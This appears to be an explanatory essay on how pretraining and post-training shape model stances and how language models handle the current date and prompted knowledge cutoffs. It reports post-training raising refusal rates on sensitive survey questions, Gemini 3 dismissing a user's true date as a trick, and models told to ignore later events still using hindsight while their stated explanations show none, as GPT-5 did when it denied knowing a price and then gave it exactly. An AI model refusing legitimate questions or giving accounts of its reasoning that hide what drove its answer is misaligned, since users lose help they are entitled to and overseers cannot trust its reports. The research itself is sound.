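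In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of varying post-training text, which is easier to change than pretraining text. They fine-tuned the same base models on one of two collections of example conversations, then compared the answers to 550 questions about contested topics. On immigration, one collection raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training. The other barely changed that share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Since the base model was the same, the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

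The dataset that produced neutral answers consists of real users' chats with GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A model can thus acquire a default from an older model's replies, even if it was pretrained on the same people's writing as before. Later training on people's preferences usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset took nearly the same positions. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset where those positions differed, preference training could shift the model's stance.

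Post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of models on conflicts between a culture's norms and a person's own wishes. Post-training made Llama more likely to side with the person, and DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to side with the norm. It can also change how often a model refuses to answer. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested an open model on surveys from the Middle East and North Africa. Its refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over successive stages of post-training, while the accuracy of its remaining answers changed little.

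Pretraining can still affect a model's behavior after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well, then gave every version of the model the same post-training. The versions trained on more favorable text still behaved better. The experiment did not test cultural assumptions.

Pretraining can also influence post-training. Developers often train a reward model, a language model that scores answers, and use its scores to train the assistant. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the values a reward model favors depend systematically on its base model's family. Reward models also tend to be less accurate on African American English texts, according to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), so their scores can steer an assistant away from the dialect.

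Surveying a finished assistant therefore can't show how much of its lean comes from the people who wrote the web and how much from those who wrote or rated sample answers. Comparing it with its base model would help, but base models give the survey answers closest to random. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also don't release the base versions of their current assistants.

For dialect, pretraining seems to matter more than post-training. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Mistral started with very different covert associations and that post-training left these almost unchanged in both models. Even training on examples in African American English changed the associations only slightly. This may be because raters notice what a model says about immigration and can reward a different answer, while a covert association rarely shows in any single reply. The eggs at breakfast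 are probably more like the covert association, because a rater who reads one pleasant story about a man eating eggs has no reason to mark it down.

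## Experiments that give a model today's date and later facts

In late 2025, several users found that Google's models could reject evidence in the prompt, such as a date or a news article, even though adding a missing fact should be the easiest correction to make with a prompt. The argument about two Eastmeres rules out correction only by instructions, and a date or an article is evidence.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it denied this. Articles, images and screenshots didn't change its answer, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* quotes his post on X, in which he wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He had forgotten to turn on Google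 Search, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. Once he turned it on, the model found the date, accepted it and reported "a massive case of temporal shock".

Two months earlier, Willison had posted a related case with another Google model, the image generator Nano Banana. When he asked it for the key events of December 2024, its reply placed that month in the future, although Google gave the model's cutoff as June 2025. A lack of later text can't explain this, because the training data ran at least six months past the date the model treated as the present.

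In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes showing the model a security camera picture and being told that the year on it was wrong. The user eventually persuaded the model that the picture was real, but only as a message from 2025 to someone living in April 2024. Others in the thread got the right date from Gemini's web app, and one reply explains that the app can search for the date or get it from another tool. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how often models deny the date.

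### Why a true date can look like a trick

Gemini 3's reported cutoff is January 2025. Its training data probably contains plenty of text that mentions November 2025, but nearly all of it must be forecasts, schedules or fiction, because nobody had yet written that month's news. On the Bayesian account, a news article dated November 2025 may therefore look more like fiction or a test than news.

More articles don't necessarily help. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the user is playing a trick, and each article is three times as likely to appear if the date is true. One article reduces the odds of a trick to 33 to 1, and ten independent articles would make the odds about 600 to 1 in favor of the true date. But someone who can fake one article can fake ten, so each article after the first few adds very little. A user can't fake the results of the model's own search as easily,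 which may be why search worked for Karpathy when screenshots had not. This explanation fits the reports, but no experiment in them could confirm it.

A model can also deny a true statement because it resembles a well-known false one. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and gave the date of his inauguration in January 2025. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without this sentence the model would have denied that Trump was president. Its training data covered his false claim to have won the 2020 election, which the true statement resembled. Anthropic removed the sentence for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

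### What developers put in the system prompt

A model's weights don't contain the current date, so a developer who wants the model to use it has to supply it in the prompt or through a tool. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time, and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date.

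It supplies later facts, as does the notice about export controls in Opus 5's prompt. The 30 October version lists Fable 5.1 among the newest Claude models, and the 9 November version lists Fable 5.2.

The prompt instructs the model to neither confirm nor deny other claims about events after January 2026 if it can't check them by searching. This should prevent the kind of argument Karpathy had. But if search is off, a user who truthfully reports a later event may get a noncommittal reply.

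Developers may also state the model's cutoff, as OpenAI does in the gpt-oss template. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, someone replying on the company's behalf confirms that OpenAI added a cutoff sentence for GPT-4o mini and explains that the model made more mistakes about the previous year's events without it. The sentence doesn't describe those events, but it replaces the model's own guess at its cutoff, which is often too early.

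In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that OpenAI's built-in prompt for GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as the cutoff. The model repeated that date and declined to present later facts as reliable. Another user got the same model to give news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. If both reports are right, the wrong date led the model to withhold up to a year of knowledge.

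GPT-5.4 followed a wrong date in its system prompt, while Gemini 3 rejected a correct one from a user. Both the model and the place where the date appeared were different, so it's impossible to tell from these two cases which difference mattered. An experiment on a small open model shows that training can strongly affect whether a model uses a date in its system prompt.

### The year a model states and the year it implies

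In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, researchers at Stanford University measured a model's sense of the present in two ways.

The *stated year* is the average of the model's answers to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", rounded to a whole year. The study calls it the declarative current year.

The researchers worked out a model's *implied year* from verb tense. They gave the model the words "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on. For each year, they added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" as the next word, and separately those of "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first for which the present and future total is higher than the past total.

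Across 13 base models, the year implied by tense missed the end of the pretraining data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the estimate from perplexity on old versions of Wikipedia pages. For RedPajama, whose data ends in June 2023, tense gave 2021 and perplexity gave June 2019. The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, which estimates the date of a model's Wikipedia knowledge rather than the end of its corpus.

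The implied year seems to come from the corpus. The OLMo 2 models were trained on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more selective one. The researchers counted the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in samples of both. By the same rule, the first sample implied 2020 and the second 2024. The models' implied year also became later between the two stages, moving from 2021 to 2023 for the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 for the larger.

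The stated year has a different origin. The small OLMo 2 base model, with one billion weights, gave years that averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts. After fine-tuning on example conversations, it gave 2023 every time. To find out why, the researchers changed the conversations and repeated the fine-tuning:

- When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently stated 2021. Learning to answer questions was enough to make its answers agree with each other, but not to bring them up to 2023.
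- When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model stated 2223.

The model also seems to process the two years differently. In the larger OLMo 2, which has seven billion weights, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal state that controlled the verb's tense. When they took the value along this direction as the model read one year and inserted it as the model read another, the tense usually changed to suit the inserted year. They found no location that mattered consistently for the stated year across differently worded prompts.

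Factual knowledge matched neither measure well. When asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Winter Olympics, the OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts and a real but older answer for 81%. A model can therefore use the right tense for 2023 and still name an Olympic host from years before.

### Changing the year with a prompt

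The researchers then put the sentence "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, using every year from 1900 to 2250, and tested two versions of the small OLMo 2. The version with ordinary fine-tuning gave exactly the target year in 50.7% of cases. The other version, fine-tuned with a system prompt that always gave the year as 2023, did so in 94.6%. Its fine-tuning prompts contained only that one year, but it learned to use other years when they appeared in the same position.

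The implied year matched the target in just 1.4% of cases for the first version and 1.7% for the second. These are some of the second version's results:

| Year in the system prompt | Year stated | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2024 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2023 |

The match rate of 1.7% (six of 351) understates how useful prompting was, because most of the targets were decades or centuries away. The implied year never fell outside 2019 to 2030, so all six matches must be among the twelve targets in that range. The prompt therefore worked about half the time for those years. Someone using a model in its first year or two after release needs only a small shift of this kind.

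A model can match the target year and still use the wrong tense in other years. The study also scored how well the tenses fitted the target across the whole period from 1900 to 2250. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always split its probability evenly between past and future would score about 0.69 (assuming natural logarithms, as is usual). For the target of 2029, the second version scored 0.91. It first switched tense in the right year, but it must have given a lot of probability to the wrong tense in many others.

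The researchers repeated the prompting test on the larger OLMo 2 and on nine models from two newer families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights:

| Model | Stated year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
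| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Qwen 3.5 27B did by far the best on tense. Its 187 matches can't all be close to the present, so a prompt can move the implied year a long way in at least one model. Gemma 3 27B did worse on tense than Gemma 3 4B, so size alone doesn't predict success. The scores count only exact matches, so a model whose implied year was always one year off would get 0%.

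No model in the study has more than 27 billion weights, and none is a leading commercial assistant, so the result for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could be quite different. The researchers still saw the shift from past to present when they tested base models, without a date in the prompt, on six other phrases and on twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The city was crowded in 2022", but all of these test grammar.

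It's therefore unclear how much the implied year affects ordinary answers. Most sentences don't pair a year with a verb whose tense is in doubt. The risk of a wrong tense is greatest for the years between the end of the training data and the present. A model told that the date is December 2026 could still write that a country "will hold" an election in June 2026. The study didn't check how often this happens in letters, summaries or advice.

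### Retraining and editing the weights

If the implied year was hard to correct with prompts only because prompts leave the weights unchanged, changing the weights should have corrected it. The researchers changed them in two ways, again on the small OLMo 2.

In the first, they fine-tuned eight copies of the model on conversations with all the years shifted. Every copy then stated its target year to within a year, without help from the prompt. The implied year moved further than it had with prompting, reaching 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058. But for targets of 1988 and 2223, the implied year stayed at 2020 and 2022, respectively.

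The second method was weight editing, which calculates a small change to selected weights to alter a particular association. One edit, to how the model completes "The current year is", set the stated year correctly for all eight targets but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. Another edit, to which tenses go with which years, brought the implied year to within six years of every target and matched five of the eight exactly, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

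Neither edit updated both years, so editing the weights has the same difficulty as prompting. These models have no single record of the present that a developer could correct. A developer has to know which of a model's behaviors depend on the date, whether they are editing the weights or writing a prompt.

### When to trust a document

Retrieval supplies later facts as well as the date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval system to count the outdated answers in old question sets. For each question whose answer can change, the system searched Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini extracted an answer from the results. If Wikipedia didn't cover the subject, the system broke the question into parts and searched the wider web.

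Human reviewers checked 105 of the answers and judged that 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence the system had found. The comparison used facts as of July 2025, a year after the release of GPT-4o mini, so the answers could include facts that the model's weights couldn't contain. The reviewers compared the answers with the documents, not with what the model would have written without them, so the percentage doesn't measure how much retrieval improved the answers.

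Retrieval can go wrong because the document is wrong or because the model doesn't follow it. Let r be the probability that the document gives the right answer, b the probability that the model would be right from its weights alone, and f the probability that it follows the document when the two conflict. If f doesn't depend on which of them is right, and the two never give the same answer, then

accuracy = f × r + (1 − f) × b

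A model benefits from following documents more often whenever r is greater than b. For an unpredictable event after the cutoff, b is close to zero, so even a mediocre source is worth following. For a fact that the model learned well and that hasn't changed, b may be 95%, and following an old or careless page will do more harm than good. A model should therefore follow documents more readily on subjects where its own knowledge is out of date, but in tests by Elbadry and colleagues, small models' confidence was a poor indicator of which subjects those are.

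Jiang and colleagues tested the case where the document is the older source. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019 that each come with a supporting passage. They measured the gap, in percentage points, between the share of a model's answers that match current facts and the share that match BoolQ's original answers. A negative gap means that the model's answers match the original answers more often than the current facts.

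Adding the passages to the prompt lowered the gap for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B by nearly 15 points, from 2.67 to −12.22. The gap also fell for the other models tested, all of them small or inexpensive, which means that the added evidence made the models' answers older.

The fault here lies with the evidence, and not obviously with the models. A user who supplies a passage usually wants an answer based on it, and a model that ignored the passages would also ignore an article about Osei. A search engine can cause the same problem by returning a page from 2019. Including each document's date in the prompt would at least give the model a reason to prefer newer evidence, though the experiment didn't test that.

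The study's estimate that 64% of BoolQ's time-sensitive answers are out of date is less convincing. If the answer to a yes-or-no question has changed, any model that answers yes or no must match exactly one of the old and new answers. The study's scores imply that Qwen2.5-7B matched exactly one on at most 41% of the questions. Either the model often answered neither yes nor no, or the software recorded changes that hadn't happened. The shift caused by the passages is more reliable, because it comes from comparing the same questions with and without them.

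The opposite failure, in which a model ignores the prompt and relies on its weights, is common enough that Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns about it. According to the guide, the model may go back to its training data if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. A true statement about an event after the cutoff can contradict the training data just as sharply, and the model can't always distinguish it from a false one.

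Google's guide suggests telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. This raises f in the formula, so it helps when the document is current and hurts when it is old. The guide's sample prompt also tells the model not to use its own knowledge or infer anything from the supplied facts. A model that obeyed would report that Osei is mayor but wouldn't conclude that Lindqvist no longer signs the permits.

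### A new fact beside an old assumption

A model can use a supplied fact without accepting what it implies about the present. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, gives examples from Gemini 3 Pro with search turned on. When the writer asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini answered Pete Hegseth, as named in the search results. But the reasoning displayed before the answer noted that the results came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me".

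When asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini found GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in the search results but described them in its reasoning as fictional projections. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it planned to write a forecast and present it as current news. The writer found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time on the supposed hypothetical, so someone who read only the answers would conclude that search had solved the problem.

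The old assumption can still cause errors when the task gives the model no reason to search. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Gemini, working inside a coding tool, offered to add references to a web page about a war. All the links were invented, and Gemini's explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. Gemini's web app gave the same user several current, working links.

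The same thing can happen with a single fact. Suppose the Eastmere model gets this prompt: "Today is 5 December 2026. Osei became mayor in August. Write her an invitation to the library's anniversary, and mention that we have also invited the previous mayor." The model uses the new fact when it addresses the letter to Osei, but then it names Hale as the previous mayor.

Hale is the likely wrong answer because he was the previous mayor when the corpus ended. Pages from March and April pair his name with "former mayor", and none describe Lindqvist that way. The sentence about Osei gives the current mayor but not the one she replaced.

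A careful model could avoid the error. It learned in training that Lindqvist took office after the March election, and the prompt gives August as the month Osei became mayor, so she probably replaced him. An instruction to check the order of events might prompt this reasoning. No such instruction would let the model infer that Lindqvist resigned, because he could also have died or lost a recall vote. If the letter thanks him for his service, the prompt needs to include how he left office, and the user has to notice that this is missing.

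## Experiments that ask a model to ignore later events

The political scientist who wants a forecast of Eastmere's March 2026 election needs the model to answer as if it didn't know that Lindqvist won, which is the opposite of supplying a missing fact.

Researchers often test forecasting on past events because the outcomes are already known, whereas they would have to wait months or years for the results of future elections. The risk is that the model's training data includes those outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training data ends before then has to predict the answer, while a later model may simply recall it. Each new model has a later cutoff, so fewer past events remain usable, and comparing several models requires events later than all their cutoffs.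 If prompting a model to ignore everything after a chosen date worked, researchers could test it on decades of past events.

People who simulate the past also want models to ignore later events. A model playing a general in 1943, for example, shouldn't plan around the Normandy landings of 1944. Researchers can filter search results by date to keep later documents out of the prompt, as *OracleProto* (2026) does, but this doesn't change what the model learned in training.

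### Acting ignorant and being ignorant

A forecasting test that asks a model to ignore later events requires that the model's knowledge of those events have no effect on its answer. It isn't enough for the model to seem unaware of them, the way an actor playing Napoleon on the eve of Waterloo can seem sure of victory although he knows how the battle ended.

Suppose a model trained only on text up to December 2025 would have given Lindqvist a 40% chance of winning. The political scientist's model, told to ignore everything after that month, gives him 70% and cites voters' impatience with Hale after twelve years. Nothing in this answer comes from 2026, yet the forecast is 30 points too high. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score,

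B = (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The model without hindsight would score 0.36 here and hers scores 0.09, so she would conclude that she had found a skilled forecaster.

Some experiments check only whether a model's answer fits the stated date, which the model could achieve by role-playing while still having information about later events. Others compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy expected without that information.

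### Changing the answer on request

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested prompted cutoffs on three sets of questions:

- *Direct facts*: 675 yes-or-no questions about things that have changed since 1960. A model whose knowledge supposedly ends in 2020 should deny that bitcoin is legal tender in El Salvador.
- *Word meanings*: 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning since 2000. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock.
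- *Consequences*: 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. With a cutoff of 2018, the model should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because only someone who knows about the COVID-19 pandemic would say 2021.

The instruction gave the model a knowledge cutoff date and told it to assume that it had never learned anything later, even things that seemed obvious. Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the success rate was about 82.5% for direct facts, 70% for word meanings and 19.2% for consequences. The instruction worked best when the question named the thing to forget. A question about the Olympics, for example, doesn't mention the pandemic, so the model has to infer that its answer depends on one.

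Models trained to reason before answering did much better on consequences. The ranges cover two wordings of the instruction:

| Model | Direct facts | Word meanings | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76–82% | 57–58% | 13–15% |
| GPT-4o | 86–87% | 69–75% | 14–20% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89–90% | 57–62% | 48–53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84–85% | 67% | 70–72% |

A model that reasons can infer that the Games take place every four years and that the next were due in 2020. This is useful for getting a plausible answer from 2018, but a model can do it even if it still has information about what happened in 2021.

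The success rates are also harder to interpret than they look. For facts and consequences, a model chose between two answers and succeeded if it changed its choice after the instruction. A model that already gave 2020 as the year of the Games would fail by keeping that answer, although it is the right one for 2018. For word meanings, a model succeeded if software rated its new definition even slightly closer to the old meaning than its usual definition was. A model that reworded its definition at random would pass about half the time, so 70% is a modest result.

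### Restating the cutoff first

A better prompt can raise these scores considerably. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models write a short sentence or two before answering. In one version the model restated its cutoff, and in another it also recalled facts relevant to the question, with their years. On the consequences set, the share of questions for which models chose the answer that fits the cutoff was:

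| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With the cutoff restated | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With the cutoff restated and dated facts recalled | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary step-by-step prompting halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning step by step leads a model to retrieve the facts it should ignore. In one of their examples, a model told to act as if its knowledge ended in December 2004 is asked when the YouTube Partner Program launched. When it reasoned step by step, it stated that the program began in 2007 and chose that year. When it restated its cutoff first, it chose "never launched".

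This result need not conflict with the success of DeepSeek-R1 and o3, because telling an ordinary model to think step by step is different from training a model to reason. The table offers some support for this distinction, since gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI trained to reason, had the highest score before step-by-step prompting and lost almost nothing with it.

The YouTube example also shows that an answer can count as correct while showing little ignorance of later events. YouTube was founded in 2005, so a person in 2004 would have asked what it was. Answering "never launched" requires knowing about YouTube and following the instruction to ignore later events. In another example, a model with a 2020 cutoff recalled that El Salvador had not adopted bitcoin that year "but plans were discussed", and then answered no. The answer counts as a success, although the recalled plans look like hindsight.

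GPT-4o scored 50.5% with the cutoff instruction alone, but Gao and colleagues had measured 14.4% with nearly the same instruction on the same set. Several changes could explain the difference. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every tested model answered correctly without a cutoff, which removed cases where a model had no later knowledge to suppress. Gao and colleagues had kept a question if at least one of three other models gave the expected answer. Asai and colleagues also offered four options instead of two, and scored the answers in two ways. The strict score, used in the table, requires the answer that fits the cutoff. The lenient score accepts any answer except today's, and is 56.7% for GPT-4o.

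Strict scoring with four options should lower the result, so most of the rise probably comes from the selection of questions. But on direct facts, a similar selection accompanied a lower score, 64.7% instead of 85.5%. Events that every model can recall may be harder to suppress when the question is directly about them. Comparisons between prompts within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two studies.

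Asai and colleagues tested whether the distance between the cutoff and the event matters. They chose 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, told the model to ignore anything after a cutoff set zero to nine years before each event, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. The instruction alone produced the expected "no" in 67% of cases when the cutoff fell in the year of the event, and in 75% when it fell nine years earlier. Restating the cutoff and recalling facts raised the average over all distances from 72% to 90%. But because "no" was always the expected answer, a prompt that made the model deny everything would have scored 100%.

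### Facts that slip through

People who ask for a forecast usually want a number or a date rather than a choice between prewritten answers. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested open-ended questions of this kind on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They first checked that a model could state the later fact, since a model can't leak what it never learned, and then asked again as of a date before the event.

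One set of questions asked for the exact dates of about 300 events that nobody could have predicted. Told that it was 11 January 2012, GPT-4o gave 13 January as the day the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground. The prompt allowed "I don't know", which was the only acceptable reply. Even with an explicit instruction not to use later information, models gave the true date this often:

| Time from the stated date to the event | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
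|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 38.0% | 26.7% | 97.7% |
| One month | 9.5% | 5.3% | 94.4% |
| One year | 3.5% | 1.9% | 71.7% |

Liu and colleagues think models link events to a rough period instead of putting them in exact order. If so, the error is most likely for events just after the stated date. That is a problem for the political scientist, whose election came less than three months after the cutoff date in her prompt.

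A follow-up prompt that asked the model whether it had used later information, and to revise its answer if so, lowered Gemini's rate to between 4 and 20%. The check works better for facts with a date attached than for listing notable research papers from the first half of a year. About 80% of GPT-4o's lists included at least one paper published after the stated date, with or without the check. The task made that mistake more likely because it asked for papers from a given year but set the date in the middle of that year.

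Liu and colleagues counted a share-price forecast as leaked if it came within 3% of the true price a year later. When told that it was 30 December 2021, Claude predicted Apple's closing price a year later exactly, at $129.93. An instruction not to use later information cut GPT-4o's leaks from 87% to 7%, but it also raised the average difference between the model's forecasts and those of human analysts from $72 to $491. At least some of the drop in leaks therefore came from wild numbers rather than from forecasts based on what was known in 2021. The instruction doesn't always have this effect, since Gemini's leaks fell from 36% to 6% while its distance from the analysts barely changed.

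### Predictions that are too accurate

Qian and colleagues used financial questions that show both whether a model's answer claims knowledge of the outcome and how accurate the answer is. The options listed each possible value twice, once as an outcome already known and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome. The models predicted the values with and without a line such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023. Answer as you would on that date."

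| Model | Claimed to know, without → with the date | Correct, without → with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

Telling the models to answer as of an earlier date almost eliminated claims to know the outcome in three of the four models, but did not change their accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know the outcome more often, for no obvious reason, and its accuracy didn't change either. When told to answer as of 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct option, 55.51, as its prediction.

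The values weren't easy to forecast, so that can't explain why accuracy stayed the same. For the period that its knowledge covers, 82% of the answers GPT-5 labelled as predictions were right. For later months, which it actually had to forecast, it got only 39% right, compared with about 27% from guessing.

Monthly prices are an extreme case, since a model either has the number or doesn't. Questions about politics and business leave more room for judgement, and the instruction has some effect on accuracy for these. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 had been settled before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. They instructed every model to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked perfectly and the two groups were equally hard, the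 Brier scores on both would be the same.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

To check whether the older questions were just easier, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so greater skill can't explain its lead on the 2024 questions. This is good evidence of hindsight, though it covers only one quarter and one pair of models.

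Li and colleagues also had the models explain their reasoning. About 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing after January 2023, yet the gap remained. An explanation that mentions no later events is therefore very weak evidence that knowledge of those events didn't influence the forecast.

The reasoning models had the cleanest explanations but the largest remaining gaps, averaging 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the other models. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are much better at keeping to a cutoff. A reasoning model can be good at working out what someone in 2018 would have said about the Olympics and still lean towards the right answer on a question with no such rule to apply. The larger gap might also just mean that these models remember more. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

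### Growth after 2010

Economists are particularly interested in prompted cutoffs because they have long records of growth, inflation and share prices to test models on. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. The model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% for 97.6% of quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards. In a test without the artificial cutoff, it was right for only 40% of quarters after its real cutoff in October 2023.

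The 40% is a very rough estimate because it comes from at most six quarters. Even without that comparison, the 98% is implausible as a real forecast, since no economist in 2010 could have predicted the next thirteen years so accurately.

That figure also depends on where the researchers put the instruction, which in that test was only in the system prompt. When they put it in the user's message instead, GPT-4o declined to answer for 32 of the 50 later quarters and answered about 67% of the rest correctly. With the instruction in both places, it declined for 38 of 51 and answered 69% of the rest correctly. The model clearly responded to the instruction in these versions, but a model that mostly declines is of little use to an economist who wants forecasts.

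Another of their tests is weaker evidence than it seems. They asked GPT-4o for the level of the S&P 500 share index on each day and told it to use nothing later than the day before. Its average error was 0.81% for days before its real cutoff and about 17% for days after. But anyone who knows yesterday's level can get close to today's. When the researchers supplied the two previous levels for days after the cutoff, GPT-4o's average error was only 0.64%. The direction of the daily change is stronger evidence. With the instruction, GPT-4o got it right 70% of the time on days before its cutoff. On later days, with the previous levels supplied, it was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

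### Why a lower score would not settle it

Suppose a better instruction brought the 98% down to 60%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this still wouldn't show that the model had set its knowledge aside. Let θ be the weights of the real model, and θₜ the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to date t. The researcher wants

answer(θₜ, question)

but can only observe

answer(θ, question + instruction)

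They prove that, without further assumptions, any answer the model gives is compatible with any value of the answer the political scientist is looking for. If her model predicts that Lindqvist will win, it may have reasoned well from the evidence of December 2025, or it may have recalled the result. If it predicts that Hale will win, it may have reasoned from that evidence and been wrong, or it may have recalled the result and be imitating a forecaster who gets it wrong. It might also be repeating what pundits said at the time. More prompts don't help, because each new answer has the same ambiguity.

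The proof is sound, and read literally it implies that the observed answers carry no information about the wanted ones, but a test can still expose a failure if we add reasonable assumptions. Lopez-Lira and colleagues themselves treat the 98% as a sign that the instruction failed. They are right to, because it's reasonable to assume that nobody forecasts growth that well.

Showing that the instruction worked is harder than showing that it failed, but it may be possible. If a model told to ignore events after a cutoff date scored the same as similar models that had not seen those events in training, on the same questions and over many subjects, the simplest explanation would be that the instruction worked on average. The comparison of DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 was a small test of this kind, and the instruction failed it. Even matching scores would not show that a particular forecast was free of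 later knowledge.

The same objection applies to training a model to forget, as long as an outsider sees only its answers. *TEMPO* (2026) instead describes leakage as a matter of how a model uses knowledge, and uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason only from evidence earlier than a given date. The model keeps the later facts. This approach fits the point that information in the weights doesn't have to affect every answer, but a researcher would still need to compare the model with one that never learned those facts to know that the training had done more than make it better at imitating ignorance.

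### Removing the clues instead

If researchers can't trust an instruction to suppress a model's memory of later events, they can try to leave out whatever would trigger that memory. Knowledge of later events can affect more than forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of judging the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might call the article optimistic, while one that knows about the 2008 financial crisis may call it negative. Extracting the names and numbers in the article is mostly safe, since the right answer doesn't depend on what happened next.

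One study tested how well hiding identifying details works by replacing names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders in transcripts of companies' calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified Apple in all 74 of its calls, and gave the right quarter and year for 93% of them. It identified the company in 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones. It did worse with short texts, naming the right company from a single anonymized headline only 7.5% of the time even among the largest firms. A model that can't name the company may still have hindsight, because it may recognize the industry or the state of the economy.

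Hiding the names also doesn't always work. The political scientist could call the candidates A and B and the town X, but the model may still recognize the race from other details, such as a mayor of twelve years facing a challenger in early 2026. If she removes those details too, there is little left to base a forecast on.

### What a date in the prompt does change

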